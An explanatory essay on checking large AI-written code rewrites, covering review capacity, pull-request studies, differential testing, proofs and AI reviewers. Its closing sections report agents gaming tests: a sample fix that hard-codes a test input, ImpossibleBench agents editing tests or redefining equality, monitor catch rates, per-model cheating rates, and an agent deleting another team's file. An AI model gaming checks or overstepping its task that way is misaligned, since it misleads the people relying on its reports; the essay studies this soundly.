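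Such a record would help with the earlier report on pressure valves, in which "may have hardened" became "hardens". A reader could see that the hedge disappeared when somebody asked for a shorter paragraph, not because of new test results. That would be reason enough to doubt "hardens", even without knowing the agent's reasoning.

Reactant's main drawback is that users have to change their habits and make every request through its annotations. It also works only on plain text files and handles one request at a time. It detects edits made by other means but can't determine who made them or why. When Xiao used it on the introduction to his own paper, 23 of the 62 recorded versions came from such edits.

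### Does the old history still matter?

Spending much effort on preserving revision history may be a mistake. Willison quotes the programmer Armin Ronacher, who asks what will happen to software now that people can reimplement it "from test suites alone". If an agent can rebuild a program in a few days from a specification and tests, a team that finds a strange line can delete it and see whether any test fails. When something breaks, the agent can fix or rebuild the affected part, and nobody needs to know which commit caused the problem.

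This argument works best for formal proofs, because nobody needs an old proof's history to trust a new proof of the same statement. The history would matter only for credit and for understanding how people found the old proof.

Chardet partly supports the argument too. The new version came mostly from a list of requirements, published documentation and test data, and it was better than the version that had grown over two decades. But Claude went back to the main detector file to check how some old settings behaved, because nobody had fully specified their behavior. The code from that session had bugs that took weeks to fix.

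Most programs have some requirements that their specifications and tests leave out, and these are often recorded in old bug reports and commit messages. An agent that rebuilt the price importer from the specification "convert the text to a number" would repeat the crash from 2019. A team can reduce this risk by having agents go through the old history before a rewrite and turn each bug fix into a test.

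```python
def test_french_thousands():
    assert read_price("1\u00a0200") == 1200
```

The original passes this test and the rewritten version fails it. Once the test exists, it matters much less that `git blame` no longer leads to Haddad's commit message.

Tests can't replace the other uses of a history as easily. If the shop's software had been charging wrong prices instead of crashing, the shop would need a dated copy of every version it had used to find out when the errors began and which customers to refund. Tests also can't show who approved a rewrite, or whether a program is an independent work or an illegal copy, since both can pass the same tests.

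## Can human reviewers keep up with cheap rewriting?

A signed approval in the revision history means little if the reviewer did not read the change. Reviewers could more or less keep pace when people wrote all the code, but AI has sped up the writing without making people read faster.

### Reading a million lines

In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246. Developers who reviewed code at 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of its defects.

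One person reading 200 lines an hour would need about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work, to read the 1,009,272 lines that Bun's port added. But *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) gives two hours as the general limit for preparing and carrying out a code inspection, and at two hours a day the reading would take ten years. Finishing it in the 11 days that the port took would require about 230 people, who might still miss nearly half of the errors.

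One careful reading, at 5,000 hours, would cost more than the entire $165,000 port if the reviewers cost their employer more than $33 an hour.

Reading faster doesn't help much. The spreadsheet paper cites measurements Russell published in 1991, and the last column below shows his reading speeds multiplied by his detection rates.

| Lines read per hour | Errors found per 1,000 lines | Errors found per hour |
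|---:|---:|---:|
| 150 | 37 | 5.6 |
| 450 | 15 | 6.8 |
| 750 | 8 | 6.0 |

Reviewers found about six errors an hour at every reading speed. If that holds generally, a team with 500 hours for review will find about as many errors by skimming a lot of the code as by reading a small part of it carefully, unless it can guess where the errors are, in which case it should read the riskiest part slowly. The code in these measurements had far more errors than most code that passes its tests today, so reviewers would now find fewer errors per hour.

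Many projects avoid the problem by keeping changes small. According to *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023), Google's guidelines describe 100 lines as a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 as usually too large, and the stable versions of Linux accept changes of at most 100 lines. Bun's port was 10,000 times the size Google considers reasonable.

A conventional review would take 5,000 hours, but a mechanical port may not need one. Much of the port repeats the same few patterns, so Sumner could check the translation rules once instead of checking every line translated with them.

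### A company that doubled its pull requests

Most teams face a steady rise in ordinary changes rather than one large rewrite. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year.

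Pull requests per active developer roughly doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers weren't simply cutting their work into smaller pieces. AI use explains at least part of the rise, though developers chose for themselves when to start using it.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, because more people were submitting them, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The table applies those shares to every 1,000 pull requests the company had at the start.

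| Human review | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Review with a written comment | 390 | 650 |
| Approval without a comment | 500 | 1,460 |
| None | 110 | 990 |
| Total | 1,000 | 3,100 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may still have read it carefully, and may have discussed it with an AI system instead of writing on the pull request. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers said they used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. But the median reviewer at He's company left comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. The extra approvals probably didn't all follow a careful reading.

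Open-source projects show similar signs. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Where experts do review the extra code, they have less time to write their own. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu et al., 2025) found that projects' core developers reviewed 6.5% more code after GitHub Copilot arrived and wrote 19% less of their own.

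### What reverts leave out

He and colleagues expected developers to revert more changes (undo them after merging) if less review let many more errors through. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly instead. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks.

This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If a third of the new pull requests had broken something important, people would have noticed and reverted many of them.

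The revert rate is weak evidence about subtler errors. Developers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change, and find undoing the change easier than repairing it. Silent errors don't lead to reverts because developers don't notice them. The Debian maintainer's edit would have looked fine by this measure for well over a year.

Large rewrites often fail the last condition. The team behind Bun's port fixed its 19 known regressions one at a time instead of reverting the port. A million-line change with at least 19 errors would therefore appear to have none if errors were measured by counting reverts.

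The total number of faults can also grow while the share of pull requests containing one stays steady, and users are affected by the total. For a typical developer, He and colleagues estimate that reverts rose 1.4 times while pull requests rose 1.8 times. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times, but without records of the bugs, He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones. Either is plausible, since coding with AI also lets a team clear its backlog.

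### More code, few more releases

The company kept its pull requests moving by letting many of them skip human review. Where people remain in the process, a rise in code should produce a smaller rise in finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found this pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

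| Activity | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---:|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it, *X*, with human effort, *H*. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. The standard formula with this elasticity is

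output = (*aX*⁻³ + (1 − *a*)*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *a* is the weight given to *X*. Suppose the weights are equal and *X* and *H* both start at 1. Doubling the code without adding human effort raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. Doubling both doubles the output.

Besides reviewing work, people also decide what to build and when to release it. Hansson, whose experience with Basecamp is described below, thinks that large organisations mostly lack ideas and lose time to communication. A release can also contain more than it used to, in which case counting releases understates the gain. Demirer and colleagues could not measure software quality directly, so their results don't show whether the missing releases were stuck in review or whether the published ones had more errors.

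### What might replace pull requests

GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month by June 2026, and programmers have begun to argue about whether pull requests can remain in use. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, reviewed 50 announcements, essays, project policies and other documents on the subject, published between October 2025 and early October 2026.

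The researchers started with a news article about Delta, a tool from the software company Zed that lets developers work without pull requests. They followed links from one document to the next until two in a row added nothing new, then ran web searches. They found 63 candidate documents and kept 50, which came from 31 organisations or people. Two AI models sorted the documents by the problems and remedies they described, and one researcher settled disagreements between the models.

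| Problem | Documents naming it | Who named it |
|---|---:|---|
| Reviewers can't keep up | 35 | Every kind of source |
| Nobody keeps the prompts and decisions behind the code | 22 | Mainly vendors |
| It is unclear what projects should expect of contributors | 21 | All nine maintainers' documents, among others |
| It is unclear who is responsible for a change | 21 | Seven of the maintainers' documents, among others |
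| Too much traffic for the infrastructure | 15 | No maintainers |

Twenty-two of the documents came from vendors. Zed offers Delta, Entire stores records of agents' sessions, Harness and Cursor host code, and CodeRabbit and Propel sell review tools. A company that sells review tools has a reason to say that reviewers are overwhelmed. But even if all 22 vendor documents named review capacity as a problem, at least 13 of the other 28 documents did too. The complaint about lost records is more suspect, because every document from Zed and Entire made it and both companies sell a remedy.

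Treude and Baltes acknowledge that their sample is not a survey of programmers and that starting from an article about Zed probably gave Zed's ideas extra weight. Their most useful finding is that none of the documents measured whether a proposed remedy improves review. Eleven propose replacing pull requests altogether, but only Zed reported doing so, on Delta's own code.

They also point out that researchers doing studies like that of He and colleagues may count a change as unreviewed when developers reviewed it in a conversation with an agent, because the pull request then contains no comments.

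### Basecamp 5

More reviewers would not solve every problem, because a review usually covers one change at a time. 37signals learned this while preparing Basecamp 5, a new version of its project management program released in June 2026, according to Robby Russell's *On Rails — DHH* (2026).

David Heinemeier Hansson, the company's chief technology officer and the creator of Ruby on Rails, told the story in a Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for DHH*). Around February 2026, the company decided that agents were good enough for its designers to do the programming. The designers knew which features they wanted and asked the agents for them. He said many of the resulting pull requests could perhaps have been justified individually, but they, "taken all together, destroyed the architecture of the system". The programmers had to restore a coherent structure by hand.

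He did not describe the pull requests. In an invented example of how this can happen, two pull requests each add a feature that must stay hidden from outsiders.

```python
# pull request 1, for the calendar
if user.is_admin or user in project.members:
    show_events(project)

# pull request 2, for the search page
if user.is_admin or user in project.members:
    show_results(project)
```

Both are correct, so a reviewer who sees either one alone has no reason to reject it. Suppose ten more follow for other features, and the company then decides that administrators should no longer see private projects. Somebody has to find and change all 12 copies of the rule, and missing one would expose private data. A programmer who saw all 12 together would have put the rule in one shared function.

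Doubling the number of pull requests doubles the reading but roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could conflict or duplicate each other, from 66 pairs for 12 pull requests to 276 for 24. Most pairs are unrelated, but someone has to know the program well to tell which ones are related.

Hansson gave no figures for the damage, and he stressed that agents had improved a great deal since February. His account of the damage is fairly credible because it counts against agents, which he is now very enthusiastic about. He also said that many companies' programs are awful after thousands of people have worked on them, so this kind of decay existed before agents, but with agents a small company can reach it in weeks.

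He wrote none of the code by hand for his latest project, a version of the Linux system Omarchy. He reviewed the overall shape of everything and read the critical parts line by line, but he did not look at much of the interface code.

### Read less, or change less

Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues in *The End of Code Review* (2026) that people should specify precisely what they want and let agents review the code. He thinks requiring people to review AI-written code is the worst arrangement, because they can't find its subtle errors by reading, so they approve whatever looks right and passes the tests. The team then has a slow process and no real assurance. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architectural choices and code that the law requires a named person to answer for.

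The growth of silent approvals supports his description of what happens to reviewers. His conclusion depends on agents being good enough to replace them, which he supports with earlier benchmarks and studies, not a new experiment. He concedes that an agent may miss errors that a similar agent makes, and suggests using several different models.

Basecamp 5 raises a problem for Monperrus's proposal. Its designers specified what they wanted, but the damage came from an accumulation of routine changes, which Monperrus would leave to agents. Nobody made a new architectural choice that would have required human approval. A specification can also omit what matters, as with the French price list.

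The opposite answer is to make no more changes than people can understand. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose this in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* for companies developing the most advanced AI, where they fear that unread code could contain sabotage as well as mistakes. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and question the people responsible, who together would have to explain every important aspect of its design, behaviour and results without help from AI. If they failed, the company could not release anything that depended on the work until they understood it. Repeated failures would force the company to withdraw earlier releases.

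Auditors would not need to examine everything. If a share *f* of a company's projects would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in *n* random audits is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 25% of the code would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. The number of audits needed doesn't depend on how much code the company writes, which helps when code is cheap to produce.

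But such audits look for widespread ignorance and could easily miss individual errors. Sumner could presumably have explained the design of Bun's port very well, but an auditor would have needed luck to ask about the constant that Claude had set to 64. Bodkin and colleagues report no trial of the idea. Audits would also slow down any company that adopted them alone, so competing companies would have a reason not to adopt them.

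Some open-source projects already limit changes, usually by restricting who may submit them. Treude and Baltes found that restrictions were the response projects adopted most often.

| Project | Rule |
|---|---|
| Rust (programming language) | AI-written changes only if disclosed, agreed in advance, non-critical and well tested |
| LLVM (tools for building compilers) | No agents acting without human approval |
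| Ghostty (terminal program) | Automatic rejection unless a maintainer has vouched for the contributor |
| Ladybird (web browser) | Changes only from maintainers |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) | No code from outsiders |

According to Ghostty's policy, the effort of contributing used to discourage poor contributions but no longer does. These rules restore some of that deterrent. They also keep out newcomers who might have become maintainers, and a rule like Ladybird's doesn't limit how much code the maintainers themselves produce with AI.

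### Do people understand code that AI wrote?

Rationing makes most sense if using AI leaves people understanding their programs less. The most direct test of this is *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026). Thirty-five students, academics and professional developers each wrote one short piece of code alone and another with an AI chatbot. For a third task, they only read the description. The researchers then planted errors in the two finished pieces and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked participants to find them.

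| Code | Planted errors found | Average time spent searching |
|---|---:|---:|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

People understood code they had produced with AI less well than code they had written themselves, but much better than a stranger's. Producing it with AI also took about 15 minutes instead of 25. For tasks this small, saving ten minutes outweighs half a minute of extra searching, even with a few more missed errors. Ten participants admitted that they had checked the AI's code only superficially, and one said they considered the work done once the tests passed and left any problems for later.

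The model was modest, each task was a single function, and the search for errors came soon after the code was written, so the size of the gap in a large program a year later is unknown. Several participants expected the gap to grow with task size.

AI use harms learning more clearly. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 developers had to learn something new. Those with AI did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later test without it. People also feel less responsible for the result. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had used AI considered 44.6% of their submitted code their own, compared with 80.8% for those who had not.

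Other results are less worrying. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) found that Copilot helped people change an existing program without improving their understanding of it, though that doesn't mean it reduced their understanding. One participant passed all 13 tests but scored 5 out of 13 on comprehension. Oertel and colleagues also cite an experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether code written with AI is harder for other developers to change later, in an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professionals. According to He and colleagues, they did not find that it was.

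The people in that last result had not written the code in either case, and a complete AI rewrite puts the original programmers in the same position. In Oertel's experiment, participants found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written and 66.9% in code they had never seen. The drop should be smaller for a faithful port, because the programmers will recognise the structure. A redesign could make most of what a team knows about its own program obsolete, even if the new code is easier for a stranger to read.

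## How can a rewrite too large to read be checked?

When nobody can read all of a rewrite, the most useful check is to compare it with the version it replaces. The old program provides an expected output for every input, and a computer can compare two outputs much faster than a person can compare two pieces of code. These checks range from the weakest, a test on a few hundred recorded examples, to the strongest, a proof that the two versions agree on every possible input.

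### Tests that record present behaviour

Before a rewrite begins, a team can run the old program, record what it does and turn the results into tests, called characterization tests. These describe what the program does rather than what it should do, so they also preserve its bugs.

An invented function shows what such tests can miss. It takes a time stored as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, a common format on computers, and returns the day that time falls on, counting 1 January 1970 as day 0.

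```rust
// old
fn day(t: u32) -> u64 {
    t as u64 / 86_400
}

// new: multiplying is faster than dividing
fn day(t: u32) -> u64 {
    (t as u64 * 407_226_529) >> 45
}
```

The old version divides by 86,400, the number of seconds in a day. The new one multiplies by 407,226,529 and then uses `>> 45` to divide by 2⁴⁵. Since 2⁴⁵ ÷ 86,400 is about 407,226,528.8, the result is almost the same, and rounding down usually removes the difference. The team records four answers from the old version.

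| Time | Seconds since 1970 | Day |
|---|---:|---:|
| First second of 1 January 1970 | 0 | 0 |
| Last second of 1 January 1970 | 86,399 | 0 |
| First second of 2 January 1970 | 86,400 | 1 |
| Last second of 31 December 2026 | 1,798,761,599 | 20,818 |

These are sensible tests, with times on both sides of midnight, and the new version passes all four. It still contains an error.

AI has made tests like these much faster to write. *AI-Assisted Unit Test Writing and Test-Driven Code Refactoring* (Smolić, Brčić and colleagues, 2026) describes a web application of about 19,000 lines that had no consistent tests. AI models wrote 382 tests for it in hours rather than weeks, and then refactored it.

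Smolić and colleagues found that nearly 40% of the unit tests the models first produced were useless. The models had instructions to raise coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, but a test can run a line without checking what it does. The researchers identified the useless tests with mutation testing, in which a tool plants small faults in the program, such as changing `<` to `<=`, and a useless test still passes with the faults in place. Even after this work, the tests ran only 68% of the lines in the modules they targeted, so a model could have changed the other lines without any test failing.

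A team can also generate the tests without a language model, so that a model's errors in interpreting the code can't carry over into them. *RefAgent* (Oueslati, Lamothe and Khomh, 2025) used an older tool, EvoSuite, to generate tests from the original Java program before its agents changed the code. If a refactored class still failed after 20 attempts at repair, the system kept the old class. With models such as GPT-4o, the median project passed 90% of its tests.

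### Old and new on fresh inputs

Differential testing doesn't require deciding in advance which answers to record, because a fuzzer can keep generating new inputs for both versions. Dristi and Dwyer, for example, used 2,000 inputs for each function.

The two versions of `day` disagree for only about one input in 160,000, so 2,000 random inputs would have about a 99% chance of missing the error. A million random inputs would almost certainly expose it, but a team that had just seen 2,000 matching answers might not think to try a million. Fuzzers that steer towards unexplored code wouldn't do much better, because the function has no branches.

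The choice of inputs often matters more than their number. A fuzzer restricted to dates between 1970 and today would never find this error. By contrast, when Sumner's team checked its port of the TypeScript program, it deliberately misconfigured real projects so that both versions had many errors to report. Most programs also keep state between calls, so the fuzzer has to generate sequences of calls, such as opening a file, closing it and then trying to read it.

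Some differences don't indicate errors, because two runs of the same program can produce different timestamps and random identification numbers, and may list results in a different order. The team has to filter these differences out before comparing, but a filter that is too broad will hide real errors. For example, a filter that ignores all dates would hide the error in `day`.

### Both versions on real requests

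A team that runs an online service can test the new version on its customers' requests. Each request goes to both versions, but customers receive only the old version's answer, and a program logs every difference between the two answers. GitHub's open-source library Scientist does this for individual functions in Ruby programs.

Real requests contain combinations that neither a tester nor a fuzzer would produce, such as the French price with a special space in the middle. The team can also use them to see how often a difference occurs and decide what to fix first. In a service that handles ten million requests a day, a one-in-a-million case occurs about ten times a day.

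However, the new version must not act on the requests it receives, or it will charge the customer twice. The team has to replace its payments, emails and database changes with harmless imitations, so the comparison doesn't check those parts. A two-week comparison will probably also miss a report that runs at the end of the year. The error in `day` would appear only if a request contained one of the affected times, none of which comes before the summer of 2036.

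Bun could not have relied on this method alone, because it runs on other people's computers. Its developers can't watch most of the inputs.

### Proof for every input

A proof has no gaps between the examples. For `day`, the claim to prove is that for every whole number *t* from 0 to 2³² − 1,

⌊407,226,529 *t* / 2⁴⁵⌋ = ⌊*t* / 86,400⌋

where ⌊*x*⌋ means *x* rounded down. A solver, a program that searches for either a proof or a counterexample, would find a counterexample here. One is *t* = 2,098,310,399, the last second of 28 June 2036. The old version gives day 24,285 and the new one gives day 24,286. From then on, the new function puts the last second of every day into the next day.

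To see why, write *t* = 86,400*q* + *r*, where *q* is the correct day and *r* is the number of seconds since midnight. Since 407,226,529 × 86,400 = 2⁴⁵ + 16,768, the new function rounds down

*q* + (*r* + 16,768 *t* / 2⁴⁵) / 86,400

The answer is correct as long as the part in brackets stays below 86,400. In the last second of a day, *r* is 86,399, so the extra term must stay below 1. It reaches 1 when *t* is about 2.098 billion, in June 2036.

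Multiplying by 3,257,812,231 and dividing by 2⁴⁸ fixes the function. The extra term then stays below 0.73 for every allowed value of *t*, so the fast version and the original always agree. Compilers, which turn source code into something a processor can run, often replace divisions this way themselves, using constants known to be safe.

A computer could also quickly try all 4.3 billion inputs of this function. If the function had two inputs of that size, trying every combination at a billion per second would take almost 600 years, but the proof might not be any longer.

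Proving that two programs always behave the same gets much harder as the programs get larger. No method can decide this for every pair, although it can be proved for many individual pairs. AI has made large proofs far less work to write, as Axiom's work on the finite simple groups shows, and Breitner's proof checker con-leche is a working program with a formal guarantee. For a program like Bun, much of the difficulty would be in specifying what it does with files, networks and simultaneous requests.

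The statement also depends on a correct description of both programming languages. If the description of Rust left out the rule that release builds skip everything inside `debug_assert!`, the proof could succeed with the page-refresh bug still there.

### Comparing structure

A simple tool can compare two versions of a program without running them. It lists the public functions in each (those that other programs can call) and reports any that have disappeared. The check takes seconds and covers every file.

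*REFINE* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) used such checks on 450 Java files, each refactored separately by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. About 9% of the 1,350 results failed to preserve the public functions' names and parameters. Gemini had the highest failure rate, at almost 14%. Asking the same models to refactor a file without the planning and checks raised the number of cases with a missing public function from 46 to 112 out of 450.

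Another of their checks looked for lost assertions and similar calls. It failed 193 files for each of the three models. Because the models edited in quite different ways, the identical counts suggest that the check may have been reacting to something in the files or the workflow. A team that gets a result like this should look at a few of the files before blaming the models. Waseem and colleagues stress that their checks can't prove that behaviour is unchanged. A function can keep its name and parameters but return different answers, as `day` does.

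A structured comparison of documents lists the items that an edit should preserve. For the earlier report on pressure valves, a program could extract every number, defined term, qualification and cross-reference from both versions.

| Item | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Number of valves | 40 | Missing |
| Definition of "failure" | More than ten seconds | Missing |
| Qualification | "may have" | Missing |
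| Title of section 4 | Storage | Disposal |

The program has to look up the title of section 4, because the words "section 4" are the same in both versions. Some of the missing items may be deliberate cuts, but an editor can check a short list much faster than two complete reports. The comparison would still miss a change that keeps every listed item, such as swapping cause and effect.

A round-trip check, as in the DELEGATE-52 benchmark, reverses an edit and compares the result with the original. It works only for edits that can be reversed, so it can't check a summary, because nobody can rebuild the original from one. Its main weakness is that it misses errors that cancel out. Suppose an AI system writes 5 March as 05/03 when it splits a ledger into several files, and reads it back as 5 March when it merges them. The merged ledger will match the original, but an American reader of the split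 files will read the date as 3 May.

### Releasing in stages

Every check so far can miss errors, so a team can also limit the damage by releasing the new version to 1% of users, watching for crashes and complaints, and then raising the share. At the 1% stage, an error that would have hit 10,000 people hits about 100. This doesn't change the number of silent errors at release, but it reduces the expected loss in the earlier cost model.

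Bun had something like a staged release, through Claude Code and the early builds, but users still ran into regressions after the stable release. Few of the early users probably had old Windows programs or the network settings that caused trouble.

A staged release needs a way back to the old version. If the new version stores data in a format the old one can't read, switching back will lose whatever users have done in the new version. The team should therefore store data in both formats until it is sure the new version works, and practise switching back before it needs to.

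Some damage remains after the code is fixed. Debian could restore the missing line, but the keys made without it were still weak. For software that makes keys, sends money or controls machines, a team needs more evidence before it releases the new version to anyone.

### Deciding what "the same" means

All these comparisons treat the old version as correct, although it never entirely is. If the two versions disagree, the new one may have introduced a bug or fixed one. One of Bun's tests failed after the port because the new version could read a settings file that the old one couldn't.

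Users can also depend on a bug. Microsoft Excel wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year because the earlier spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 did. Correcting this would change the number behind nearly every date in existing spreadsheets. According to Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, once a program has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, whatever its documentation promises.

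Requiring a port to behave exactly like the original would be safest for users, but the port would then have to copy every old mistake. If it only had to match the documentation, it could break undocumented behavior that people rely on. Someone has to decide case by case which differences to allow.

*CodeMidas* (2026), which builds programming tasks for training AI, uses the task description to draw this line. An agent runs a reference program and records its outputs as tests. An agent then goes through every test and removes requirements that the description doesn't support, such as the exact wording of an error message or the order of a list, though the tests still require the right kind of error. In a real rewrite this could remove too much, because another company's program may search for the exact wording of an error message.

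A rewrite is easier to check when deliberate changes in behavior are made separately. Suppose the old program leaves a stray space at the end of every line and the new one doesn't. Every output now differs, and a real regression can go unnoticed among thousands of harmless differences. If the team first removes the space from the old program, those differences disappear from the comparison, and the revision history shows that the change was deliberate.

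### Review by a second AI

Comparing the old and new versions won't reveal some errors, such as a security hole that both contain or a mistake in a new feature. AI review can cover the whole text of a rewrite that is too large for people to read.

The usual method is to give the change to a fresh AI session, without the author's reasoning, and tell it to find faults. Anthropic's guidance, cited in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026), recommends a second agent with no memory of the change because it will be less biased. Bun's port used at least two such reviewers for each piece of code.

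Agents are poor at noticing their own mistakes within one session. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked ten current agents to build software features in 2 to 10 stages without telling them whether earlier stages had worked. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the error. Agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 49.3%.

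That is a good reason to use a separate session, though the experiment didn't test whether one would have found the errors. A reviewer who sees only the change is also at a disadvantage. Hudson, for example, understood the Debian patch only after opening the whole file. A reviewing agent should probably have the surrounding code, the old version and the specification, but not the author's explanation of why the change is correct.

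How much an AI reviewer catches depends heavily on the task. In Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini's *ImpossibleBench* (2025), AI monitors caught 86 to 89% of agents' cheating on short programming exercises, but only 42 to 65% in larger projects with many files. These were deliberate tricks by older models, and ordinary bugs may be easier or harder to notice. Still, the drop suggests that an AI reviewing a million lines may miss more than its results on short programs would indicate.

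False alarms can make a reviewer useless even if it detects many errors. In the Python study described earlier, an expert disagreed with about two-thirds of GPT-5.2's reports of changed behaviour. Suppose a rewrite has 1,000 parts, ten of which contain an error. A reviewer that detects 65% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the sound parts will produce about 105 reports, and only six or seven will be correct.

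The team can reduce this burden by requiring any reviewer that reports changed behaviour to supply an input for which the old and new versions give different answers. A computer can quickly check that the answers differ, so people only have to look at the reports that pass.

Using several reviewers helps only if they miss different errors. Two reviewers that each miss 20% of errors will together miss 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they always miss the same ones. Models from one family have similar training, so their misses probably overlap more than those of models from different families, but the detection rates above don't measure this overlap.

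Models from different companies can also make many of the same mistakes. In Kaliutau's test of 80 altered passages, Gemma wrongly approved 61 and DeepSeek 60 when the rest of the text was reworded, so both must have approved at least 41 of the same passages. Using the two together would have caught fewer errors than using GLM alone, which wrongly approved only 18. A team should therefore test its reviewers on planted errors before relying on the number of reviewers it has.

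### A 189-file refactor without human review

The AICode case relied unusually heavily on AI checking. AICode is a coding agent made by the Paris company AI Sovereign Labs. In a paper dated 31 July 2026 and published in August, AICode's developer, Joël Abenhaïm, describes using the agent on its own code, 717,725 lines that he maintains alone. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model.

In AICode, closing a panel used to stop the AI request running in it. Abenhaïm wanted the request to continue, and the panel to show everything correctly when reopened. Large parts of the program relied on a panel staying open until its request ended. The old program had no equivalent behaviour to compare the new behaviour with.

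The agent first wrote a specification, which grew to 55 pages. In 14 more sessions it compared the specification with the existing code and corrected about 85 mistakes in the specification. Abenhaïm then froze the specification, and the agent wrote the new code. In another 17 sessions it compared the new code with the specification and made 116 corrections. Nobody read the new code or ran the program until two sessions in a row had found nothing to correct.

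The change affected 189 files, took three days and cost $2,430, including an earlier step that had moved some of the code. Abenhaïm found no bug when he first ran the program or in about 30 later sessions, and the existing tests showed no regression. He published more than 1,500 pages of logs and specifications.

The result is impressive for one person supervising the work over a series of afternoons, but he also designed the tool, ran the trial and reported the outcome, and his company distributes the tool. The trial covered one task and included no comparison with another method. The code is closed, so outsiders can try the finished program but can't inspect the change for faults. He states most of these limits in the paper.

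The two clean sessions are weaker evidence than they seem. The number of corrections had not been falling steadily, and the model made ten in the session just before them. If each remaining error has a 30% chance of being found in one session, it has a 49% chance of being missed in two. Ten such errors would almost never all be missed, so the clean sessions suggest that few errors of that kind remained. But more sessions won't find an error that the model never recognises, and the same model wrote the specification, the code and every review.

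On the Hugging Face page for *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, a reader asked how Abenhaïm knew the agent had chosen correctly where his request left a choice open. He replied, "I don't," and said the task was too complicated for him. He compared himself to a manager who looks over a team's work, runs it and approves it.

### Tests that the agent can see

Abenhaïm's agent also wrote tests for its own code. Such tests are useful during the work but are weak evidence that it is finished, because an agent can make a test pass without doing the job. Here is a "repair" of the price importer after it failed the test for a French price.

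```python
def read_price(text: str) -> Decimal:
    if text == "1\u00a0200":
        return Decimal(1200)
    return Decimal(text.strip())
```

The test passes, but every other French price with a space in it still crashes the import. An agent allowed to edit the tests could have deleted the test instead.

Zhong and colleagues measured such cheating by making the tests impossible to pass honestly. They changed the tests to contradict the written task, for example by requiring an answer of 3 where the task implied 2, and told the agents to follow the task. Any agent that passed must have cheated. GPT-5 cheated in 76% of one set of tasks based on real projects, but in only 2.9% of comparable short exercises. Agents edited the tests, wrote special cases for them, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded.

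Models from late 2026 still cheat, but the rate varies widely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios. The other rates below come from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
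| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's figures include more than cheating on tests. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The figures are not rates of bad code, because the scenarios offer an opportunity to cheat that many ordinary tasks don't. They are also uncertain, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. These limitations could not explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. For a rewrite with thousands of separate tasks, the choice of model could matter more than most of the precautions around it.

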